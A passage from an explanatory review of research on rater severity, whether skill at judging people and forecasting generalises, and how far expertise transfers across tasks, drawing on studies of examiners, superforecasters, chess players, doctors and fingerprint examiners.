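Wᵢⱼ is the extra severity of rater j on task i. If the rater in the example is 0.5 logits harsher than usual on one task, the candidate's chance of passing it falls from 50% to 38%. W has the same role for severity as domain-specific accuracy had for accuracy in the previous section. If every W is zero, a rater's severity estimated on some tasks applies to all tasks.

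Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, applied the same method to accuracy by changing the outcome. Instead of whether the examinee's answer passes, the model predicts whether the rater's verdict matches an expert's:

log odds of a match = ease of judging the examinee + ease of judging the question + accuracy of the rater

A rater-by-question term shows whether a rater is unusually accurate or inaccurate on a particular question. Nine raters marked 200 examinees' answers to 15 short questions from a German listening test, and 92.8% of their verdicts matched an expert's. Only 3 of the 135 rater-by-question terms for accuracy were statistically significant at the 5% level. In the severity analysis, which included the expert, 4 of 150 were significant. Chance would produce about seven in each case.

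Both severity and accuracy held steady from question to question, with one clear exception, a rater who accepted 92 answers to a question when the model predicted 120. This was an easy test of transfer, though, because the questions were all of one type and the raters had a list of correct answers to follow.

### Examiners who stay harsh

The best evidence that a rater's severity lasts comes from a British clinical examination for physicians. McManus, Thompson and Mollon, in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (2006), analyzed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave between 2001 and 2004. Two examiners watched each encounter between a candidate and a patient and marked it independently. Because both saw the same performance, any steady difference between their marks had to come from the examiners.

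Examiners accounted for 12% of the systematic variance in marks, candidates for 87% and the choice of clinical task for 1%. Where an average examiner would be equally likely to give "Fail" or "Pass", an examiner one standard deviation harsher would favor "Fail" by about 58 to 42. Adjusting the marks for examiners' severity would have changed the overall result for about 4% of candidates.

McManus and colleagues then estimated severity separately for earlier and later sittings, with different candidates and different pairings of examiners. For the 749 examiners who worked in both periods, the two estimates correlated at 0.46. The correlation was 0.60 among those who had seen at least 200 candidates and only 0.13 among the 47 who had seen the fewest. Severity that is fairly stable but badly measured by small samples would produce this pattern.

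A stricter comparison used the first three and last three sittings, which were at least a year apart. The correlations were 0.40 for the busiest examiners and 0.44 for the next busiest group. The reliabilities of the severity estimates were 0.63 and 0.61, so perfectly stable severity would have given a correlation of about 0.62. Correcting for noise gives an estimated true correlation of roughly 0.65 to 0.70. McManus and colleagues interpret the results as confirming that severity is stable, but they leave room for some real change.

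Lunz (2007), in *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, found even less change. She compared 115 graders who had worked in at least two of three annual sittings of a medical oral examination. Despite training and standardized materials, the graders' severity differed by more than three logits in each sitting, but only one grader's severity changed significantly between years. Chance would be expected to produce five or six such cases at the 5% level, so the test may have been too conservative, but the results show no sign of widespread drift.

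People's leniency in first impressions also tends to carry over from one group of strangers to the next. In *Perceiver Effects in First Impressions Reflect Generalized Stereotypes* (Rau, Lawless DesJardins and colleagues, 2021), 146 students discussed a moral dilemma in small groups and then rated one another's personalities. Two to four weeks later they did this again with a new group of strangers. How favorably each student rated others correlated at 0.46 between the two meetings, after correcting for measurement error. In a second study, 295 participants moved through up to four groups in one session, with a different activity in each, such as getting acquainted, competing for prize money or solving test problems. Favorability correlated at 0.53 across these groups.

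The preference for the high or low end of the scale, whatever the question, was a little more stable, at 0.57 and 0.58. Tendencies tied to a particular trait carried over less well. The correlation was 0.30 for seeing others as especially extraverted and 0.09 for seeing them as especially conscientious, though the confidence interval for conscientiousness was too wide to rule out a moderate correlation. Rau and colleagues had no true scores, so their results are about habits and not accuracy. The results fit Crow and Hammond's warning, since the broadest habits, which have least to do with the person being rated, carried over best.

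### Harsh on one criterion, lenient on another

Raters can be consistent overall and still vary in severity from one part of an examination to another. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, studied a German language test for foreign university applicants. The 29 raters of the writing section differed in severity by up to 4.26 logits, about a third of the range among examinees. Two very lenient raters gave one examinee an average score of 4.50, enough for the top level, but adjusting for their severity lowered it to 4.03, one level down. The same adjustment would have changed the level of 13.5% of examinees in writing and 17.1% in speaking.

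Eckes then tested whether each rater was equally severe on the three writing criteria (overall impression, treatment of the task and use of language). In 33 of the 87 combinations of rater and criterion (38%), the scores were significantly higher or lower than expected from the rater's general severity. In speaking, this happened in 43 of 279 combinations of rater and task (15%). Chance would produce about 5%.

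These percentages show that the interaction exists but don't measure its size. Each combination of rater and writing criterion had about 94 ratings, enough to detect fairly small shifts, whereas each combination of rater and speaking task had about 58. This difference in sample size could account for part of the gap between 38% and 15%. Eckes thinks the speaking result may still be the more serious problem, because all the speaking tasks were supposed to measure the same ability, while the writing criteria were meant to measure different things.

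An adjustment for general severity would therefore be wrong for some raters on some criteria. A rater who is harsh about language and lenient about treatment of the task could have an average severity of zero, so the basic model would not adjust their scores. Yet an applicant with good arguments and weak grammar would do much better with this rater than one with good grammar and weak arguments.

### Hawks, doves and examiners who are both

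Doctors call harsh examiners "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". Recent work by Homer on a British licensing exam for doctors who trained abroad suggests that these labels leave out part of what examiners do. Candidates complete a series of short clinical stations, and at each, one examiner gives a detailed score out of 12 and a separate overall grade from "fail" to "good".

Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, estimated the severity of 862 examiners from 442 sittings. Severity in the detailed scores correlated at 0.76 with severity in the overall grades, and the examiners could be sorted into a hawkish group and a doveish one. But the examiners gave both marks to the same performance at the same time, so a high correlation is expected and is weak evidence that an examiner would be just as harsh on a different task.

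*Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) examines how examiners' detailed scores rise with their overall grades. A typical examiner gives 31% of the available marks to a candidate graded "fail" and about 17.5 points more for each higher grade. Once the model allows for the grade, differences between examiners in the marks they give for a "fail" account for 34% of the variance in scores, and differences in how much they add per grade account for another 7%. The two are negatively correlated (−0.62), so examiners who give more marks for a "fail" tend to add fewer for each higher grade.

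Consider an examiner who starts one standard deviation higher than average and whose steps are one standard deviation smaller. The model's estimates imply these scores:

| Overall grade | Typical examiner | This examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 31% | 38% |
| Borderline | 48% | 52% |
| Satisfactory | 66% | 67% |
| Good | 83% | 81% |

This examiner is lenient with weak candidates and slightly harsh with the best ones, so the examiner would seem lenient in a weak group and a little harsh in a very strong one without having changed. An apparent change in severity between two settings may therefore come from a different mix of cases, much as kappa can change when accuracy does not.

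Homer (2025), in *Going beyond hawks and doves*, compared pairs of examiners who ran the same station in parallel, over 10,226 administrations. He fitted a line for each examiner showing how detailed scores rose with grades. In 56% of cases the two lines crossed, so one examiner was more generous at low grades and the other at high grades. That figure probably overstates the problem, because each line is fitted to a few dozen candidates at most, and even identical examiners' lines would often cross by chance. The 2023 estimates are better evidence because they separate steady differences between examiners from noise.

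How much paired examiners disagreed hardly depended on the type of station, which explained only 0.4% of the variation. Pairs could agree closely or poorly on practical tasks, prescribing and simulated emergencies. This doesn't show that the same examiners are harsh at every type of station, which is what matters for transfer. Homer's 2023 analysis had too little data on each examiner to let severity vary by station, and the model McManus and colleagues used couldn't separate that variation either.

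### Why leniency changed between jobs

The results on severity look contradictory until one compares what changed between the first set of ratings and the second.

| Study | People rated | Scales or criteria | Time between ratings | Did severity carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunz | New | Same | A year or more | Yes, for 114 of 115 graders |
| McManus and colleagues, first and last sittings | New | Same | At least a year | Largely |
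| Rau and colleagues, first study | New | Same | 2 to 4 weeks | About half |
| Rau and colleagues, second study | New | Same | Same session | About half |
| Eckes, writing | Same | Different | Same examination | Partly |
| Borman | New | Different | About a week | No |

The time between ratings probably doesn't explain Borman's result, because severity persisted over much longer gaps in the medical examinations. Eight tapes were probably enough to measure leniency, since it was consistent within each job. Borman's raters were students rather than experienced examiners, which may matter, but the students in Rau and colleagues' first study kept about half of their positivity with entirely new people. A difference between the jobs in the mix of good and bad performances can't explain the result either, because Borman set the same average and spread for both.

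That leaves the change of job, which also changed the scales. Severity seems to depend on a rater's idea of what counts as good enough on a particular scale. An examiner who has decided what a competent physician should be able to do can apply the same standard every year, but a student who switches from rating recruiters to rating managers has to form a new one, which may be harsher or more lenient. Rau and colleagues' second study fits this account, because the activity changed each time but participants always rated the same personality traits on the same scale. Halo and restriction of range depend less on any particular standard, which would explain why they carried over in Borman's experiment when leniency didn't.

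This explanation is plausible but untested. Borman changed the job and the scales together, and the examination studies didn't compare the same examiners' severity across different jobs. A direct test would have the same raters judge two jobs on two occasions each, using some of the same scales for both jobs, to separate the effects of the job, the scale and the day.

For now, a school can probably reuse a severity correction for a teacher who marks the same kind of history essay next year, but it should estimate a new one if the teacher moves to chemistry or to a new mark scheme. If several teachers mark some of the same work, the school can do this without accepted answers, but it needs a fair amount of marking. In the physicians' examination, the standard error of an examiner's severity was about 0.19 logits after 50 candidates and 0.09 after 200, while the standard deviation of severity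 across examiners was only 0.33. Skill at putting people in order is harder to measure again because it requires accepted answers, and Borman's students kept only part of that skill when they changed jobs.

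## Whether there is a general skill of judging people and events

A general skill of judging would have to carry over between tasks that differ more than the two similar rating jobs Borman's students did. Someone who had it would be good at recognizing emotions, detecting lies and judging strangers, and perhaps at predicting elections too. Psychologists have studied all of these, and the evidence for a general skill is much clearer in forecasting than in judgments of people. Part of that difference is real, but part comes from what researchers compared.

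### Many tests of reading people

Psychologists call the ability to judge other people's emotions, intentions, personality and truthfulness interpersonal accuracy. Schlegel, Boone and Hall (2017), in *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, asked whether this is one skill or many. They gathered 622 correlations between pairs of tests, covering 135 tests and 13,683 people in 103 samples. The average correlation was 0.19. If scores are roughly normal, whichever of two people scores higher on one test will also score higher on another about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

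Noise in the tests must account for some of this. The table corrects the 0.19 correlation for attenuation at several assumed levels of reliability.

| Reliability of each test | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 |

Grossman's film test, with a reliability of 0.59, would be close to the second row. Noise could explain the whole gap between a correlation of 0.19 and a perfect one only if the tests had a reliability of 0.19, which would make them nearly useless. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate general skill, but not with a dominant one unless the tests are very poor.

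The average also combines similar and dissimilar pairs of tests. Schlegel and colleagues found higher correlations between tests in similar domains and between tests that used similar methods. They suggest that skill clusters within domains, so someone who is good at one test of emotion recognition tends to be good at others. But two tests that use short silent videos might also correlate because some people are good at watching such videos. Separating the two explanations would take a study that varied domain and method independently, for example by testing both emotion recognition and lie detection, each from video and from sound.

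### One trait at a time

Even within judgments of personality, someone who can tell which strangers are extraverted may have no particular talent for telling which are conscientious. *How do different ways of measuring individual differences in zero-acquaintance personality judgment* (Hall, Back and colleagues, 2018) combined five studies in which people judged strangers on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Accuracy on one trait correlated only very weakly with accuracy on another.

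Short tests may exaggerate this. In *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, Jaksic and Schlegel (2020) looked for earlier studies comparing personality judgment with emotion recognition. Most of the studies they found had asked judges to rate six strangers or fewer. Some people are much easier to read than others, so a judge's score on so few depends heavily on which strangers they rate.

Jaksic and Schlegel had 121 judges rate 30 people on eight traits. The judges saw ten people in photographs, ten in silent 30-second videos and ten in videos with sound. With this longer test, judges who were better at recognizing emotions were also better at ranking people on a trait and at spotting what was unusual about each person. Accuracy was unrelated to the judges' understanding of what causes emotions. Jaksic and Schlegel interpret interpersonal accuracy as a set of correlated skills, each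 specific to a domain.

Researchers had to remove a version of what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy from judges' scores. Most people rate themselves as fairly agreeable, for instance, so a judge who gives every stranger the typical personality can score well without noticing anything about any of them. For most traits, the accepted answers were the strangers' own questionnaire responses, so a judge who saw through someone's flattering self-image would lose points.

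Other comparisons also gave mixed results. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* (2021) analyzed 89 people who had each rated 30 faces. Those who were better at judging intelligence were also better at recognizing emotions, but neither ability was related to accuracy at spotting psychopathic traits. Each person's accuracy at judging intelligence was measured as the correlation between their ratings and test scores across the 30 faces. These correlations averaged 0.13 and ranged from −0.44 to 0.46. With only 30 faces each, 89 equally skilled people would produce a range about as wide by chance. Most of the spread is therefore probably noise, although the link with emotion recognition suggests that some real differences exist.

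*Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (2023) compared recognizing emotions with inferring people's unspoken thoughts and feelings. Scores on tests of the same kind correlated with each other, but only weakly with scores on the other kind. Professional helpers, including those trained in therapy, were no better than other people at inferring unspoken thoughts.

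### Lie detection and readiness to believe

In lie-detection studies, unlike tasks where the accepted answers are doubtful, the researcher knows which statements are lies. But it is still a question whether people differ in accuracy at all, or mainly in how readily they believe what they hear. Bond and DePaulo examined this question in a 2008 meta-analysis. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarizes their result as showing that accuracy depended more on who was speaking than on the judge's ability.

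A tendency to believe people can easily be mistaken for skill at detecting lies. Suppose two judges can't tell lies from truths, and one believes a random 80% of statements while the other believes a random 20%. If half the statements are true, each judge is right 50% of the time. If 80% are true, the trusting judge is right 68% of the time and the suspicious one 32%. Each would score about the same on a second test with the same mix, so a researcher could mistake their consistency for a stable difference in skill. Scoring lies and truths separately would reveal the bias, because the trusting judge would believe 80% of the lies as well as 80% of the truths.

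Law and colleagues tested people's ability to detect lies in their native language and in a foreign one, and found no individual differences in either. If that is right, two lie detection tests may correlate weakly because there is almost no skill, general or specific, to transfer. In the model of accuracy used for the fifty evaluators, a low correlation could instead mean that skill is specific to the test.

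Some researchers think that a few people are real exceptions. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008), who is not the Bond of the meta-analysis, showed students and law enforcement personnel videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in their first assessment. In a large group, however, some people will score high by luck. If 200 people guessed on 20 statements, about one would be expected to get at least 16 right. A second assessment with new statements is the right check, and Bond's design included one. Even two real experts would raise a correlation across a whole group only slightly, so their existence is compatible with Law and colleagues' result.

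### Good judges need readable people

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether some people are exceptionally good judges of personality. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the evidence until recently suggested that most people are fairly good at judging personality and differ little in this ability.

Rogers and Biesanz (2019), in *Reassessing the good judge of personality*, suggest why good judges were so hard to find. They started from Funder's 1995 model, in which an accurate judgment requires a person who gives off relevant cues and a judge who notices and uses them. In four large samples, good judges were much more accurate than others, but this advantage was strongly evident only when the person they judged was easy to read.

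This result matters for any test of transfer, because it means that a fully general skill can produce low correlations. Suppose that differences in skill have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points of accuracy when people are easy to read but only 2 points when they are hard to read, and that every test has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if it is the same skill throughout, the expected correlations vary widely:

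| People in the two tests | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Easy to read in both | 0.72 |
| Easy in one, hard in the other | 0.31 |
| Hard to read in both | 0.14 |

A researcher who found the 0.14 correlation might wrongly conclude that judging isn't a general skill, because the tests gave good judges no chance to stand out. Correcting for attenuation would recover the right answer in principle, but with reliabilities this low the corrected figure would be very unstable. The model behind the fifty evaluators leaves out this effect, because in it general accuracy adds the same number of points in every domain.

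Rogers and Biesanz found no such pattern for a judge's tendency to see people favorably. Judges did not reliably form more positive impressions when they met someone whom others tended to view positively. If this habit depends less on the person being judged than skill does, it should carry over more easily to new people, as Rau and colleagues found.

### Superforecasters

The best case for a general skill comes from forecasting. In four tournaments sponsored by the research agency of the US intelligence community, thousands of people estimated the probabilities of events such as UN recognition of a Palestinian state. Each year the organizers designated the most accurate 2% as superforecasters and grouped them into teams. The superforecasters came from fields as varied as law, pharmacy and photography, and the questions covered too many subjects for any of them to be an expert in most.

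People selected for high scores usually score closer to the average on the next test, because some of their success was luck. For example, if two rounds of forecasting correlate at 0.40, the top 2% in one round will on average keep only 40% of their lead over the average in the next. The superforecasters instead became more accurate. This suggests that they had real skill, though their new teammates may also have helped, since they shared more information and discussed more than regular teams did.

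In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested whether the superforecasters' skill extended beyond forecasting by running two surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some of the forecasters took both.

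Several tasks measured coherence, which is how well judgments follow the rules of logic and probability. In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts are cracked. A screening device flags 9 of those 10, but also 10 of the 990 sound parts. How likely is a flagged part to be cracked? Of the 19 flagged parts, 9 are cracked, so the answer is 9/19, or 47%. The table shows how many people answered each coherence task correctly. The first three tasks come from the first survey and the others from the second.

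| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a useful pair of clues | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a useless medical test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
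| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The superforecasters ranked highest on every task, but the differences on the first task were not statistically significant. Once chance is taken into account, they were also no better than regular forecasters at declining the useless test.

In another task, people put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" in statements about world events. Mellers and colleagues used it to measure discrimination, meaning how far apart people placed different phrases, and consistency, meaning how precisely and steadily they read each phrase, which is different from repeating one's own verdict on the same case. Superforecasters placed "almost impossible" and "almost certain" further apart than the other groups did. They also gave narrower ranges of plausible meanings, averaging 20 percentage points for "almost certain" in the second survey, compared with 39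 for undergraduates. But the event in the statement affected all three groups' readings to about the same extent.

### What else sets superforecasters apart

The comparison groups differed from the superforecasters in more than accuracy. The regular forecasters had worked alone, without training in probabilistic reasoning. The undergraduates were on average about 17 years younger than the forecasters, and none had a degree, whereas about two-thirds of superforecasters had postgraduate degrees. Superforecasters were also more motivated, judging by how many questions they attempted and how often they updated their forecasts. Of those invited to the first survey, 69% of superforecasters responded, compared with 48% of regular forecasters. Any of these differences could have helped superforecasters on a probability puzzle, and Mellers and colleagues did not adjust for them.

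Intelligence is probably only part of the explanation. In the tournaments, it correlated at 0.23 with forecasting accuracy, so it accounted for about 5% of the variance. Knowledge of probability may matter more for the puzzles. Superforecasters who got a puzzle in the second survey wrong were generally as far off as other people who got it wrong. This would fit with more superforecasters knowing the rule for updating a probability, but not with their having a better feel for probabilities in general. The phrase task also favored people who had spent years putting numbers on uncertain events.

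Mellers and colleagues also combined each person's results into a single score. The correlation between this score and being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, or 0.73 and 0.84 after correction for unreliability. They conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

The corrected figures overstate the evidence for a general skill. They imply reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51 for the combined scores. Mellers and colleagues estimated reliability from how well the different measures agreed, so a person who was good at coherence but poor at discrimination counted as evidence of noise. The correction therefore removes differences in specific skills along with measurement error. It estimates how strongly superforecasting is related to whatever the measures have in common, but is weak evidence of how well one kind of judgment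 predicts another.

The correlations between the separate measures are more informative on that point. They ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged only 0.20, even though the sample mixed elite forecasters with undergraduates, which should have produced higher correlations than a uniform group. Mellers and colleagues attribute the weak links between coherence and accuracy in most earlier studies to samples that varied too little in skill.

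Weak links can still be useful for combining forecasts. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which researchers gave more weight to forecasts from people who did well on coherence tasks. In some cases this improved accuracy by more than 30% over a simple average.

### Past forecasts as a guide to future ones

Superforecasters are an extreme case, but Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied ordinary volunteers in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. They analyzed a 2018 tournament with 188 questions on topics such as the Mexican presidential election, the price of gold and whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They compared the accuracy of 326 people on the first 94 questions to be resolved with their accuracy on the last 94.

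They scored accuracy in three ways. The simplest compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. The second also allowed for timing, since an event is easier to predict the day before than three months before. The third gave more weight to questions that better separated good forecasters from weak ones. The correlations between the two halves were 0.36, 0.40 and 0.36, so the more elaborate methods made little difference here.

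A correlation of 0.40 is high given how little data there was on each person. People chose which questions to answer and answered 14 on average, or about seven in each half. If skill was stable over the season and the halves were equally noisy, an accuracy score from one half would account for about 40% of the lasting differences between forecasters. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together explained 14%. Himmelstein and colleagues found that such traits help predict accuracy at the start of a tournament, when nobody has a record, but past accuracy becomes the better predictor as results come in.

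Scoring forecasters on actual outcomes is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. One is to ask people to predict what other forecasters will say. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, this method identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. However, it depends on the crowd being fairly accurate and would penalize someone who was right when most people were wrong.

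*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025), a preprint from a team led by Himmelstein, reports a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of questions, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. A test can explain 75% of the variance in scores only if at least 75% of that variance is signal, so the result requires either much more data on each forecaster than the 2018 tournament had or a correction for noise. The result is strong evidence that forecasting accuracy is a measurable skill, but it doesn't show that the skill extends to other kinds of judgment, because the test and the outcome it predicts both measure forecasting.

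### New topics and new tasks

The 0.40 from the 2018 tournament and the 0.19 from tests of reading people measure different things, so they don't show that forecasting is about twice as general. The 0.40 comes from one task, putting probabilities on events, with new questions in each half, while the 0.19 comes from pairs of different tests, many of which asked for different kinds of judgment. When Mellers and colleagues compared different kinds of judgment, the average correlation was 0.20, almost the same as for reading people. Skill seems to carry over much better to new topics within a task than to new tasks.

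Even the evidence about topics is indirect. Himmelstein and colleagues split the questions by date rather than subject, so both halves covered a mix of subjects. A forecaster could do well on both by being excellent on economics and average on everything else. A stricter test would score the same people separately on different subjects, such as elections and commodity prices.

Still, one reason to expect forecasting to be more general than reading people is that the way a forecaster uses probabilities affects accuracy on every topic. The tournaments used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42, and an overconfident one who says 90% will average 0.50. This overconfidence worsens the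 score equally whether the questions are about elections or gold prices. In ratings of employees, a habit like severity can be separated from the ability to rank people correctly, but in forecasting, knowing how confident to be is part of the skill.

Forecasters can also make up for what they don't know by doing research. Questions in the 2018 tournament stayed open for 68 days on average, long enough to read about an unfamiliar country and revise an estimate several times, so diligence helps on any topic. A judge watching a stranger in a silent 30-second video can't look anything up, and trying harder won't reveal a trait that the stranger doesn't show.

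Differences in feedback may widen the gap. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. A forecasting question eventually gets a public answer, but people seldom find out whether their first impression of a stranger's conscientiousness was right.

The forecasting results are encouraging in one respect for a school moving its marker from history to chemistry, because the topic changes but the marker is still marking answers right or wrong. They would be less relevant if the school also asked the marker to judge how clearly students explain themselves. But a forecaster has weeks to research an unfamiliar question, while a marker with 200 chemistry answers to get through may have to rely on what they already know.

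## Domain knowledge and the boundaries of expert accuracy

Knowledge is usually specific to one subject, so experts who rely on it should be accurate in that subject and about average elsewhere. Studies of chess players, doctors, fingerprint examiners and radiologists broadly support this. But experts often keep some of their advantage outside their field, and how much they keep depends on how the new task differs from their usual work.

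### Patterns in memory

The classic evidence comes from chess, where experimenters show players a position for a few seconds and then ask them to rebuild it from memory. When the position comes from a real game, a master can place 20 or more pieces correctly, far more than a weaker player can. But Chase and Simon (1973) report that masters do no better than anyone else when the same number of pieces are placed at random.

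Masters therefore don't have better memories in general. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remembers the groups. Short-term memory has room for only about five chunks, so a master who recalls 20 pieces must be fitting about four into each. A random position contains few familiar groups, so the advantage disappears.

Later experiments found that strong players usually recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, perhaps because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on any board. Players also recall a position less well when experimenters replace it with its mirror image, which suggests they remember patterns on particular squares and not just abstract shapes.

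If expert judgment works the same way, experts reach verdicts by matching new cases to patterns learned from old ones, ideally with feedback on which verdicts were right. Their accuracy should then last as long as new cases contain those patterns. The chess experiments measured memory, not the accuracy of verdicts, but fingerprint examiners show a similar effect in a task closer to judging. Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021), in *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, found that examiners searched efficiently for the useful features of a print, but not for less useful features or for features in scrambled prints.

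The theory doesn't predict how different a new case has to be before the patterns stop helping. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, cite examples where expertise transfers and where it doesn't. Experts on modern cars are better than novices at telling modern cars apart, but not antique ones. Skilled baseball players, however, can transfer some of their ability to cricket.

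### From one patient to the next

Doctors' performance seems to vary even within their own profession. In their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found that a doctor's success on one case was a poor guide to success on another, which medical educators call case specificity. The obvious explanation is that a doctor's knowledge varies by topic, since one who knows a lot about heart failure may know little about thyroid disease. According to *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008), the finding moved research away from general skills and toward content knowledge.

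If that explanation is right, a student who doesn't know a disease should do badly on most questions about it, so a student's results should vary between cases but be similar within each case. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) tested this in *How specific is case specificity?*, using three Canadian licensing examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination presented a series of cases with one or more questions about each.

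The students performed inconsistently. The variance from students doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions averaged 0.1106, more than five times the average of 0.0195 for particular cases. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within the same case.

These figures also limit how well one case can predict another. General differences between students were the smallest source of variance, so they contributed no more than about 0.0195. With one question per case, the correlation between two cases could be at most

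0.0195 / (0.0195 + 0.0195 + 0.1106) = 0.13

With three questions per case, the limit rises to 0.26, and with unlimited questions, to 0.50. So asking few questions about each case can make performance look much more case-specific than it is. But 0.50 is still far from 1, so noisy questions can't fully explain the apparent case-specificity.

The variation between questions is harder to interpret. A student who misses one question about a patient may lack a narrow piece of knowledge, such as the right dose of a drug, or may have misread the question. When each student answers each question only once, the two look the same in the data, just as a weakness at building circuits looked the same as a bad day in Shavelson and colleagues' science tests. Doctors and students may also have more than one method of reasoning, with results that vary according to the method a case prompts.

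In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether case specificity is a measurement artifact. They note that measures of clinical skill contain much more error than measures of physical traits such as thumb length, and that psychologists have used this error in building theories of clinical reasoning. The calculation above suggests that their concern is justified, although some case specificity would probably remain with better measurement.

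On either account, someone choosing an evaluator can learn little about performance on the next case from a test built on one or two cases, and extra questions about the same patient are a poor substitute for new patients. Norman, Bordage and colleagues found that two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores for a fixed testing time, though reliability was only about 0.58.

### Fingerprint examiners and upside-down faces

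A more direct test of the boundary is to give experts material from outside their field. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, did this with fingerprint examiners from Australian police forces. In their first experiment, 16 examiners and 16 undergraduates had to click on the odd one out in arrays of 40 prints, such as a loop among 39 whorls. They then looked for one man among 39 women, or the reverse, in upside-down photographs of faces, which most people have had little practice with.

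| | Examiners | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd fingerprint | 92% | 32% |
| Found the odd face | 74% | 61% |
| Average time, fingerprints | 11.4 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Average time, faces | 21.7 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

Fingerprint examiners normally compare two prints side by side rather than search for one in an array of 40, so their expertise carried over to a very different task. Their lead over the undergraduates fell from 60 points with fingerprints to 13 with faces, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant. The examiners also took almost twice as long, so even the 13 points may reflect patience more than skill.

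The second experiment used new groups of the same size and removed the option of taking longer. People saw two images for 0.4 seconds and judged whether they showed the same finger or, in the other half of the experiment, the same upside-down face. Examiners scored 0.78 on fingerprints and undergraduates 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On faces, examiners scored 0.59 and undergraduates 0.57.

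Searston and Tangen conclude that expertise with fingerprints did not generalize to a new class of images, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' lead on faces runs from about −1 to 26 points, so a large advantage remains possible. In the second, everyone was close to guessing on faces, so differences in skill would have been hard to detect. The examiners' lead on fingerprints was also not significantly larger than their lead on faces.

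A study of radiologists, who look for small abnormalities in complicated images, had a similar result. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) had radiologists and laypeople search busy pictures for hidden targets, such as Waldo. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the radiologists took longer to search the pictures and to first look at the targets. Nodine and Krupinski conclude that radiologists' expertise comes from medical training and experience, not from superior visual skills in general. The change in task was larger here than from fingerprints to faces, because both the material and the kind of target were new.

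### A general eye for matching

The evidence of general skill is better when the material changes but the task stays the same. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Match me if you can*, tested 248 untrained people in two experiments. Each person saw pairs of faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases from guns and artificial prints, and judged whether the two items came from the same source. The artificial prints came from carved potatoes, so nobody could have had experience with them.

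People who were good at matching one kind of item tended to be good at matching the others. In the first experiment, a single component accounted for 42% of the variance across the four tasks and a motivation questionnaire, which corresponds to a modest average correlation of a little under 0.4 between the matching tasks. Faces, the most familiar material, correlated least with the other tasks, averaging 0.27 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second.

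The ability seems to be specific to comparing things. Growns and colleagues found that matching was unrelated to motivation and mostly unrelated to two other visual skills they measured in the second experiment: finding an object in a crowded display and learning how often shapes appear. This may help explain why radiologists had no advantage at finding Waldo, which requires search rather than comparison.

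Untrained people might rely on a general ability that experts no longer need. To test this, Growns and colleagues (2024) gave 85 forensic examiners and 93 novices similar matching tasks with four kinds of item. The examiners specialized in faces, fingerprints or firearms, and nobody had experience with the fourth kind, prints from stamping tools. The table gives average scores in d′, a measure of how well people can tell matches from non-matches, whatever their tendency to answer "same" or "different". A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone with no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 1 means 69% correct, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%.

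| Items compared | Novices | Face examiners | Fingerprint examiners | Firearms examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 2.20 | 2.91 | 1.34 |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.39 |
| Unfamiliar prints | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

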